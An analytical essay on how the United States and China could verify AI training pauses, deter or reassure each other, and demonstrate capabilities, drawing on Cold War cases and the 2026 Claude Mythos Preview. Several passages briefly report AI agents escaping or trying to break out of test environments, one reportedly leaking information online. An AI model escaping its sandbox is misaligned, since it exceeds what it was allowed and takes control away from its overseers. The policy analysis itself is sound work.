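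| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to break out of its test environments |

No outside body is known to have confirmed that any of this training stopped. Before the first pause became public, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra, its next major model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This confirmed the company's stated plan, but not what its computers were doing. Anthropic planned for METR to independently review the incidents that led to the pause, not whether training had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. They had not verified the repairs, according to The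 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Beijing could have checked very little. It could see that Astra was not yet on sale, but companies delay products for many reasons. Satellites would have shown the same buildings and cooling towers as before. Power use need not have fallen, because the companies could use the idle chips for other work. Even a power meter on site might have helped little in August, because OpenAI was still training smaller models. Chinese spies inside either company could have learned more, but Beijing would then have been relying on them rather than the announcement.

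Outsiders could infer little about training from what Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It later said that it had halted higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, and the halt quite possibly included that Friday. Both statements can be true, since most of its training may have continued, but no outsider could have deduced the halt from the first statement. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October and said so on 23 October. For those three weeks, a foreign government that relied on public statements would have thought that OpenAI's pause was still in force.

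The pauses were costly, if the companies' accounts are accurate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. But Beijing could not see those costs, so the pauses are weaker evidence for a Chinese official than for someone who already trusts the companies.

The Soviet moratorium was far easier to check. Gorbachev announced it in advance, it lasted long enough for others to prepare, and a single large test would have exposed a breach. The American seismologists started recording about six weeks after their agreement. Both of OpenAI's general pauses would have ended before monitoring that took as long to set up could begin.

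A company that wanted Beijing to believe it had paused training could announce the start and end dates beforehand and shut down an entire site. A data centre that stops drawing 100 MW also stops giving off 100 MW of heat, and an infrared satellite has a good chance of detecting the change. Shutting down the site would cost much more than moving its chips to other work, and the company might still train elsewhere. A cheaper arrangement would let Chinese scientists install their own power meter at a declared site, as Americans did with seismometers in Kazakhstan. The United States would presumably want a meter in China in return.

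Better evidence of a pause would still not settle the motive for it. In September the state-owned newspaper China Daily called American appeals for a slowdown "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Someone who holds that view could accept that OpenAI had stopped a training run but say it did so to repair its security before a stock market listing. That explanation would resemble the American reading of the Soviet moratorium, and it would be partly true, since OpenAI said it was repairing its security.

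### Sabotage and the need to observe

Some strategists want states to rely on threats instead of promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force.

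The threat of deterring a superintelligence project works only if rivals notice the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they may not. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and laboratories spread across many sites are hard to watch at once. Spying also raises tension, because an agent who monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

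A simple calculation shows how much detection the threat requires. Let p be the chance that rivals detect and stop the project, L what the builder loses if they do, and G what it gains if they don't. The builder is deterred only if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means that

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate above 50% is enough. If the prize is worth ten times the loss, rivals have to stop the project more than 91% of the time. Supporters of MAIM believe the prize could be lasting dominance over every other state, so on their own assumptions the required rate is very high.

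A government can also mistake harmless projects for bids for dominance. Suppose that 5% of the large projects it watches are such bids, and that its analysts flag 90% of these but also 20% of the harmless ones. Only about 19% of the flagged projects would then be real bids. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly be attacking harmless ones, and each attack could start a war.

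Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this in the original proposal. They wrote of the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's project. They wanted states to develop ways of telling destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody would attack a data centre that only served consumers. They also expected AI-assisted verification to help later, when development might need fewer computers or become less centralised.

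Their first point is stronger than the satellite evidence suggests, because spies can also read a laboratory's messages. AI Frontiers itself describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax". Barnett and Scher (2025) criticise the scheme in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, but they agree that visibility is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They doubt that this will last. The answer about AI-assisted verification is weaker because, for the period when states would need verification tools most, it relies on ones that nobody has built yet.

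MAIM also gives states a reason to make their AI projects harder to observe. A laboratory that expects sabotage will guard its networks, scatter its computers and understate its progress. American laboratories are already tightening security because their own AI agents have escaped, and the same measures will keep out some Chinese spies. As security improves, Washington and Beijing will increasingly need agreed access to keep observing each other's projects.

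## Promises not to exploit a lead in AI

A government that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project fears what the rival would do if the project succeeded. The rival can guard its laboratories, but it can also try to remove the fear by convincing other states that it would not use its lead to harm them. Political scientists call this second approach reassurance.

### Why peaceful intentions are hard to prove

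A state that offers reassurance wants its rival to believe that their goals are compatible, so that the rival does not arm against it or attack it. When a state makes a threat, it instead wants the rival to believe that their goals conflict and to give something up as a result. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it, though not impossible.

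Peaceful intentions are hard to signal partly because even a sincere leader usually has to give something up to show them. By contrast, a leader who will fight for a province loses nothing by vowing publicly to do so, because he will never break the vow. A leader who wants peace becomes weaker against every other enemy if he disbands tank divisions, and he gets less defence for his money if he avoids the most efficient weapons because they would suit an attacker. Honest states therefore often send only weak signals, which dishonest states can copy without losing much.

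Rising states have the most reason to fake peaceful intentions, because they will be stronger if their rivals stay patient for a few more years. Yoder applies this to China in the early 2000s. China avoided containment and kept its economy growing by cooperating with American-led institutions, which suited it whatever it meant to do later. American observers could therefore learn little about its intentions from its cooperation. Rising power makes threats more credible, however, because a state that is willing to fight while it is weak will be more willing once it is strong.

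The rival also has to work out which goal an act serves. Hitler explained his demands in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans, which alarmed the Allies less than a plan for wider expansion would have. A rival can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how far another state's goals conflict with its own. The United States quarrelled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, but once it had won those disputes, the two countries turned out to agree on most of the issues that mattered more to Britain.

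### Earning trust in small steps

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that reassurance can succeed only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his model, two states decide whether to cooperate on something small, see what the other did, and then decide whether to cooperate on something larger.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with simple payoffs:

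| Type of player | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

These are the payoffs in the second round. In the first round they are multiplied by α, which measures how much the first round matters compared with the second.

Suppose each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign. A hostile player who fakes cooperation in the first round loses α, whatever the other player does. It then has a 20% chance of gaining 2 by exploiting a benign player in the second round, for an expected gain of 0.4, so it will fake cooperation if α is below 0.4. A benign player who cooperates in the first round loses α if the other is hostile and gains α if the other is benign, for an expected loss of 0.6α. It also has a 20% chance of gaining 2 from cooperation in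 the second round, so it will cooperate if α is no more than about 0.67. The first round therefore separates the two types if it is between 40% and 67% as important as the second.

Kydd finds that some such range exists however little the players trust each other, but it shrinks quickly as trust falls. If each player thinks it only 10% likely that the other is benign, the first step has to be between 20% and 25% as important as the second. If negotiators chose a first step slightly below that range, any hostile state would copy it, and if they chose one slightly above it, nobody would cooperate.

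Yoder and Haynes ran versions of this game in the laboratory with 321 people and found that reassurance worked less well than theory predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first step was smallest and nearly 85% when it was largest. But when the chance of meeting a benign player was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even with first steps of intermediate size.

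### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy at the end of the Cold War. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth, within two years, without asking the West for anything in return. It would withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions stationed there. It would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft in total across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union. Gorbachev also promised to remove the units that specialised in crossing rivers under fire.

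NATO's great fear was an armoured attack across Germany with little warning. Such an attack would have needed tanks near the border and a way to cross the rivers, so these cuts would have hurt a state planning one far more than a state that wanted only to defend itself. Soviet nuclear weapons still protected the country from invasion. But the cuts were a sacrifice even for an honest Soviet government, because the same troops helped keep friendly governments in power, most of which had fallen by the end of 1989.

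A hostile Soviet Union might also have made the cuts if it could no longer afford its army and wanted to recover before competing again. American officials took this possibility seriously. That month Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee that nobody would have believed his office if it had predicted the cuts a week earlier. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said on television that Gorbachev seemed interested in making trouble within the Western alliance. President George H. W. Bush ordered a policy review that took months.

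In April the American intelligence agencies disagreed over whether Gorbachev wanted a breathing space or had fundamentally rethought Soviet policy. Bush said in May that it was time to move beyond containment, but he still asked for more Soviet action. In September, after the first tank divisions had left, the agencies concluded that NATO could expect more warning of an attack than they had estimated earlier in the decade. Their reassessment took most of a year and depended on the withdrawal of tanks that they could count.

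*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) examines nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. Bowen concludes that American policymakers correctly judged the troop cuts Gorbachev announced in a 1988 speech but misjudged an earlier round in 1956. The size of the cuts cannot explain the difference, because the Soviet Union announced a reduction of 1.2 million men in 1956. Bowen argues that policymakers believe a foreign leader who puts his own political position at risk, for example by acting against the interests of his armed forces. Gorbachev seems to have taken such a risk. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, retired on the day of the speech, and reports at the time linked his departure to the cuts, although he stayed on as an adviser to Gorbachev.

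The United States could take the time to count Soviet tanks because the Soviet Union was growing weaker. A government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming lead in AI may not think it can wait a year, because the rival would be growing stronger.

### The fear of a decisive lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. They call this policy "restraint". Its purpose is to avoid a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be worse off if it fights later. A government that expected the United States to destroy it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

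The attack could be something short of an invasion. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists missile strikes on data centres, sabotage, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers. He also thinks China might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work and then copy it, in which case an attack would harm China's own plans. In another chapter, Fearon doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, because even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a country that had well-protected nuclear weapons. But a government's mistaken fear of a decisive advantage could still start a war.

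Patell and Guest identify two reasons why American promises would be hard to believe. One, the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold for a much stronger future United States. The country's good conduct today is poor evidence of how it would behave then, because other states can still punish it for bad conduct. Losing a sum of money that would hurt it today may also seem trivial once AI has made it much richer.

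In Kydd's model, this undermines trust built in small steps. If a hostile player could win 20 in the second round instead of 2, it would fake any first step worth less than 4, while a benign player would still risk no more than 0.67. Reassurance requires the benign player to be willing to risk more than the hostile one, and here it would risk less.

The other reason is that a state's intentions can change, which is known as the type shift problem. American presidents leave office after at most eight years, and a leader who does not want to dominate other countries today may want to once it becomes easy. A rival could judge the present government's intentions correctly and still be wrong about those of the government that will hold the advantage.

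### Why an aggressive state would pay more

The appendices to Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling game to this situation. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The payoffs in the table are invented numbers and exclude the cost of any signal.

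| Outcome | Restrained United States | Aggressive United States | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The United States gains the advantage and does not exploit it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The United States exploits its advantage | 0 | 30 | −100 |

The rival will attack if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 10 in a war.

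Suppose the rival will hold back only if it sees the United States incur a sunk cost. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 10, which is what it saves by avoiding the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 40, because it avoids the war and then gains 30 from exploiting its lead. The aggressive type would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained type would, so neither sunk costs nor installment costs can separate the two.

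An aggressive government would generally give up at least as much for leadership in AI as a restrained one. A restrained government could value leadership very highly for the sake of economic growth and new medicines, and would then give up a great deal to enjoy them in peace. But an aggressive government would enjoy the same benefits and could also use its lead for conquest.

Tying hands works differently because the United States incurs a penalty only if it exploits its lead. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive United States has nothing to gain by breaking its promise. Both types will then make the promise and keep it, so the rival still does not know which type it faces but no longer needs to. If the penalty is only 20, the aggressive type gains 10 by breaking its promise, and a rival that thinks the United States is more than 10% likely to be aggressive will attack.

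Patell and Guest also calculate how much change in American intentions a rival could tolerate. If p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the cost of war to the rival and V the rival's loss if the United States exploits its lead, the rival holds back only if

p ≤ c ÷ V

With the numbers in the table, p can be no higher than 10%. If the chance of such a turn were 2% a year, the total risk would pass 10% in the sixth year.

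In the formula, any government that turns aggressive also exploits its lead. This is too pessimistic if the penalty is large enough, because a penalty of 30 deters a government that would gain 30 from dominance, no matter when it became aggressive. The promise would fail if a later government valued dominance at 50, or had become so powerful that the penalty no longer hurt it.

### Penalties and deposits

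Few penalties for breaking a promise are as large as the gains from dominating the world. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering as an admired leader, but probably not enough to make its promise credible.

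American law could add to the penalty for breaking such a promise. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning a surprise attack intended to prevent retaliation. It could also limit how long the president may hide covert action from its intelligence committees. These laws would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. New rules for weapons developed with AI could also alarm the rival, because they would suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

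The United States could instead place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. This is a reducible cost, and it does not depend on anybody's disapproval. In the example above, a deposit worth 30 would be enough.

One obstacle is deciding when to return the deposit, since an aggressive government could wait until it had its money back and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of them in a country it does not control and run them remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy them.

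The size of the deposit is a harder problem. A deposit of 30 is useless if dominance turns out to be worth 300, and AI may create so much wealth that any fixed sum becomes trivial. The deposit could grow with the American economy or consist of things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as historical treasures. A dominant United States might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. That would be harder than striking the rival alone, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such an arrangement today.

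A machine could also impose the penalty, for example by cutting the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a legal mechanism of this kind. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month over Russian and Chinese objections. Iran could not prevent the punishment, but a dominant United States might be able to. An automatic mechanism could also respond to forged evidence and disable American defences when the United States had done nothing wrong.

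### Limits built into AI and weapons

A promise would need no penalty if the United States could not break it. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. Developers could make this promise harder to break by writing the principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, and training their models to follow it. A model that reliably refused to help conquer another country would be a real obstacle to conquest.

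No developer can yet make a model refuse reliably. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would have to check the original model and then confirm that nobody had altered it. Until it can do both, a specification is mainly a public commitment, though it would bind the developer somewhat if rules made changing it slow and conspicuous.

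Limits in hardware would be harder to remove. Engineers have proposed devices on AI chips that would stop models from acquiring certain dangerous abilities, but these may take several years to develop. Even if they worked, a model with no knowledge of weapons could still help with physics or biology research that the American armed forces could turn into weapons.

The weapons themselves could also have limits. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. To reassure a rival, they would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal. They would also have to identify attacks correctly, even if an aggressive American government tried to fake one or an enemy tried to hide a real one.

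A limit on where a weapon can go is simpler, because the weapon only has to track its own position. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate either, so it would no longer deter that adversary.

The most complete solution is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it extremely difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its lead later. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that could not design decisive weapons or would always refuse to. A rival that was sure of this would no longer need to fear American intentions. But to be sure, it would have to know that the United States had no secret models, which no one can verify with present methods.

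The guarantee would also have to hold as AI advances, because a model that refuses to design weapons might still help build a successor that would design them. Each model would have to refuse to help build any successor without the same limits. Nobody knows how to make that work over many generations of models, and it could be dangerous if it did work. Developers need to be able to correct a model that turns out to have harmful goals, and a mechanism that stopped anyone from changing a model's respect for sovereignty could also stop them from fixing a flaw.

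### How sure a rival needs to be

Dan Hendrycks, one of the proposers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and Adam Khoja see little point in such efforts. They wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", so they prefer deterrence. The obstacles above give this view considerable support. A state that wrongly trusts a rival with a decisive advantage may never get the chance to retaliate, as it could after a broken trade agreement.

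Patell and Guest accept that none of their measures would probably reassure a rival that was certain it faced an aggressive United States on its way to a decisive advantage. But they argue that real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Reassurance then only has to bring the rival's overall fear below the point at which it would go to war.

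Suppose the rival puts the chance of each of these three points at 50%, given that the ones before it hold. Its overall estimate of the danger is then 12.5%, above the 10% at which it would attack in the earlier example. If American measures persuade it that the chance of an aggressive United States is 35% instead of 50%, the overall estimate falls to just under 9%, and it holds back. If the rival were already certain of the first two points, the same measures would leave its overall estimate at 35%, and it would attack.

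A rival may also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case the promise has to last only until the rival catches up. If the chance that the American government turns aggressive is 2% a year, the risk is about 6% over a three-year lead and 18% over a ten-year lead.

This reply is persuasive, but it depends on how much the rival thinks it has to lose. If the rival valued its survival at 1,000 instead of 100, it would attack at any risk above 1%, and modest reassurance would not be enough. But the rival would lose far more than 10 in a nuclear war, which makes it more patient. Even a rival that decides against war may be frightened enough to develop its own AI recklessly.

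The US government could reduce the danger by saying less about how AI will increase American power. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises the state leading such a race not to oversell the military potential of its technology. He adds that the US government can do little to prevent this, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

Mueller also discusses leaving American AI facilities open to attack, so that rivals could punish the United States if it broke its promise. This conflicts with protecting the facilities from a preventive attack. It may also be impractical, since private companies own most of the facilities and have spread them over many sites.

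A rival's own actions can make American promises more informative. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising power could adopt a limited containment policy and keep to it however well the other state behaves. A hostile state would then gain less by pretending to be peaceful, because it would meet some resistance anyway. China's effort to make its own advanced chips could have this effect if it continued whatever the United States promised. An aggressive United States would gain less from a false promise of restraint, and China would have somewhat more reason to believe an American promise that required the United States to give something up.

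## Demonstrations of capability

Mueller advises the leader of an AI race to say little about what its technology could do in a war. That advice suits a government that wants to calm its rival, but one that wants to deter an attack or negotiate from strength needs the rival to know what it has. The most convincing way to do this is to show the system at work.

### Why a working system persuades

A public test is harder to fake than an announcement. In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a weapon that can shoot down a missile in flight. If states with the weapon announce it 80% of the time and states without it bluff 50% of the time, an announcement should raise the rival's estimate to 29%. If states with the weapon stage a successful public test 40% of the time and states without it fake one 2% of the time, a test should raise the estimate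 to 83%.

The second figure depends heavily on how hard the test is to fake. If the rival believes that states without the weapon could fake a success 20% of the time, the same test should raise its estimate only to 33%. The sender therefore gains by letting the rival take its own measurements, because a test that only the sender's engineers can see is hardly more credible than an announcement.

Observers may also judge a display by how it looks. The strategist Edward Luttwak noticed that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae in full view, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145* that the Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American technology was far superior. The AlphaGo matches probably impressed Chinese officers for a similar reason.

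### To reveal or to conceal

A demonstration shows the rival that a capability is achievable, and the rival may then copy it or prepare a defence. On 13 November 1984 the United States carried out its second test of a missile that a fighter aircraft would fire at satellites. The missile had not yet hit a satellite. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a history drawn from the papers of a Soviet defence official, reports that the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, Kontakt, two weeks after the test.

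Some weapons lose much of their value once the enemy knows about them. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2020 article by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, notes that most earlier scholars saw little reason for states to reveal such weapons. Green and Long think this view needs qualifying for long peacetime competitions, in which a state may benefit politically for years from having revealed a weapon and never fight the war. In their account, a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could achieve the same effect by other means or when it doubts that the rival can find a countermeasure.

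A simple formula captures the argument. Let D be the political gain from revealing a weapon and W its value in war if it stays secret. Let s be the share of that value that the state could replace by other means, and r the chance that the rival counters the weapon after seeing it. The state should reveal the weapon if

D > r(1 − s)W

Suppose the weapon is worth 10 in war, the state could replace 20% of that value, and the rival has an even chance of countering the weapon if it is revealed. The expected loss from revealing it is then 4, which exceeds a political gain of 3, so the state should keep it secret. If the state could replace 60% of the value, the expected loss would fall to 2 and it should reveal the weapon. It should also reveal it if it could still replace only 20% but the rival's chance of finding a countermeasure were 20%, because the expected loss would be 1.6.

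Green and Long tested their theory on the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which lasted for most of the Cold War. American officials repeatedly had to decide how much to disclose as the technology on both sides changed. In January 1986 the head of the US Navy wrote publicly that in a war his forces would go after Soviet submarines, including those carrying ballistic missiles, but he did not explain how they would find them. Holmes recommends this kind of partial disclosure, in which a state shows what it can do but hides the technical data that would help an enemy counter it.

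The Pentagon treated stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, in much the same way. It announced the technology in August 1980 but did not show the first such aircraft, the F-117, until November 1988, five years after it became operational (Mahnken 2020, *Selective Disclosure*). In 1986 the defence secretary kept the F-117 out of a raid on Libya to avoid revealing it. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade, so r was low. The Soviet Union still raised its air defence budget by 8% a year once the F-117 was in service.

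Election campaigns also influenced the timing. The Carter administration made its announcement partly to answer critics who blamed it for cancelling a bomber. The Reagan administration waited until just after the 1988 election to avoid being accused of playing politics, as Carter's had been. A Soviet analyst who assumed that Washington chose both dates for their effect on Moscow would have been partly wrong.

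### Applying the choice to software

A software flaw is an extreme case of a weapon that depends on secrecy. Once an attacker reveals the flaw, the developer can often fix it within days, so r is close to 1. A state that wants to use a flaw it has found should therefore keep it secret.

An AI model that finds software flaws can look for another after one is repaired, so its owner can publish a few discoveries as proof of what the model can do and lose little. If the owner wants safer software, the repairs are a benefit.

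Copying is a greater danger with software than with submarines. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without repeating the training. Even a rival that steals nothing learns that the effort is likely to pay off. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, took up the risk that revealed technology will spread. In the formula, the expected cost of copying, K, goes on the right-hand side:

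D > r(1 − s)W + K

If the political gain is 3 and the expected military loss is 2, a state should reveal its model when K is below 1 and conceal it when K is above 1.

### The interceptor test of 1984

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was meant to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. Its most famous early success came from the Homing Overlay Experiment, an Army project begun in 1977. The Army wanted to destroy a warhead by colliding with it instead of using a nuclear explosion, as earlier interceptors had done.

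The first three tests of the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment failed. In the fourth, on 10 June 1984, the Army launched a mock warhead from California and fired an interceptor at it from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, about 4,500 miles away. The interceptor found the warhead with an infrared sensor, opened a net of metal spokes 13 feet across, and hit the warhead more than 100 nautical miles above the Earth. SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an official Army history, gives their combined speed as more than four miles per second.

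In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that officials had rigged the test to fool the Soviet Union, and that Congress had been fooled too. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined the records. Its report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), confirmed a plan to deceive Moscow but found that it had not affected the results. The Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits in the first two tests. Mahnken explains that the testers were going to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, but it missed by too much. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test.

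GAO concluded that the collision in the fourth test was real and had destroyed the target. It also found that the Pentagon had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. However, the Pentagon had not told Congress about the brighter target or the deception plan. The Army's historians quote GAO's finding that nobody rigged the experiment but do not mention the plan.

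The test therefore proved that an interceptor could hit a warhead in space, though under favourable conditions. A Soviet observer who confirmed the collision by radar would not have known about the brighter target. The test also could not show how the interceptor would perform against hundreds of warheads arriving together.

According to Mahnken, the Pentagon abandoned the deception because officials could hardly present the system as reliable after two clear misses, and because the plan was difficult to manage and took up staff the programme needed elsewhere. The main reason he gives is that Moscow would have doubted American technological superiority more widely if it had discovered the trick. In the earlier example, raising the suspected rate of fakery from 2% to 20% reduced the effect of a successful test from 83% to 33%. One exposed fake could have similarly reduced the effect of every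 honest test that followed.

### What Moscow believed and what it did

Podvig's documents make it possible to compare the Soviet estimate of SDI with Soviet policy.

| Period | Soviet estimate | Soviet policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Washington wants to weaken Soviet retaliation; officials do not yet grasp the programme's scale | Public condemnation |
| 1984–85 | Prototype beam weapons are unlikely before about 2000 | Large research programmes to match SDI |
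| 1986–87 | Cheap countermeasures would defeat the system | Plans for countermeasures, less work on beam weapons, and a missile treaty without limits on SDI |

The Soviet leadership first made a judgement about American intent, before the United States had demonstrated anything. An imperfect missile shield could not stop a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike had destroyed most of them on the ground. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

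Soviet experts were sceptical of SDI's capability. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons, which were supposed to be central to SDI, and gave the estimate for 2000. The Soviet Union had worked on similar lasers and closed one large programme in 1978 after disappointing results. Podvig does not link any of the Soviet decisions he describes to the interceptor test of June 1984.

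The Soviet Union responded on a large scale despite the sceptical estimate. In July 1985 the leadership approved two collections of projects, on ground-based missile defence and on weapons in space. They were meant to provide the technology for a Soviet shield by 1995 if one proved necessary. The defence industry had lobbied for them, and SDI gave it a good argument. Many of the projects were older than SDI, and some had little to do with it. The leadership also feared that existing arms control treaties were collapsing.

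Policy changed again after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. Engineers proposed missiles that would finish their powered flight sooner or rotate so a laser could not heat one spot, and simple weapons against satellites. Most of these ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap. They gave the leadership the confidence to cut missiles without first securing limits on SDI, and in December 1987 it signed the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

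By early 1987, Soviet leaders had begun to worry about how their own demonstrations would look. That February, officials cancelled experiments on Skif-DM, a spacecraft meant to test parts of a laser weapon, that would have tracked targets and simulated the laser's exhaust. These would have resembled weapons tests while Moscow was arguing for a ban on them. Skif-DM was launched on 15 May with most of its experiments removed, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit.

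The documents count heavily against the claim that SDI forced Soviet concessions. They contain no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI, and Podvig concludes that the programme made disarmament harder. Others believe that SDI frightened Moscow into ending the Cold War. Mahnken quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, who remembered that the leadership "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". Dobrynin and Podvig may both be right, since Soviet leaders could have been alarmed in 1983 and less worried four years later, when their engineers had found ways to counter SDI.

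The Soviet response was largest when Soviet experts already doubted that SDI would work. A government that demonstrates a weapon to change a rival's policy therefore has to consider who in the rival's government will use the news, and for what purpose.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said that some of these skills had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and that it escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet.

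Anthropic disclosed much of what the model could do but did not release it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to American technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

Outsiders could check only part of the demonstration. Any engineer, including a Chinese one, could examine the repaired flaw in FFmpeg, because the library's code is public. But outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of the escape. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model separately that month. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. But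 the network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-protected one.

Beijing would not see a British government institute as neutral, but the institute had no product to sell. Chinese commentators seem to have accepted the main claim even earlier. In the days after the announcement, ChinaTalk found few observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities, although some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI".

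Chinese interest in copying Mythos was public by June. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou runs a business that would profit from a Chinese programme, much as Soviet design bureaus profited from SDI, so his alarm is weaker evidence of what the Chinese government believes, though he may still be right about the threat.

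### The reports from Beijing

In August 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and that they questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. China's foreign ministry referred questions to other authorities, and its commerce ministry did not reply.

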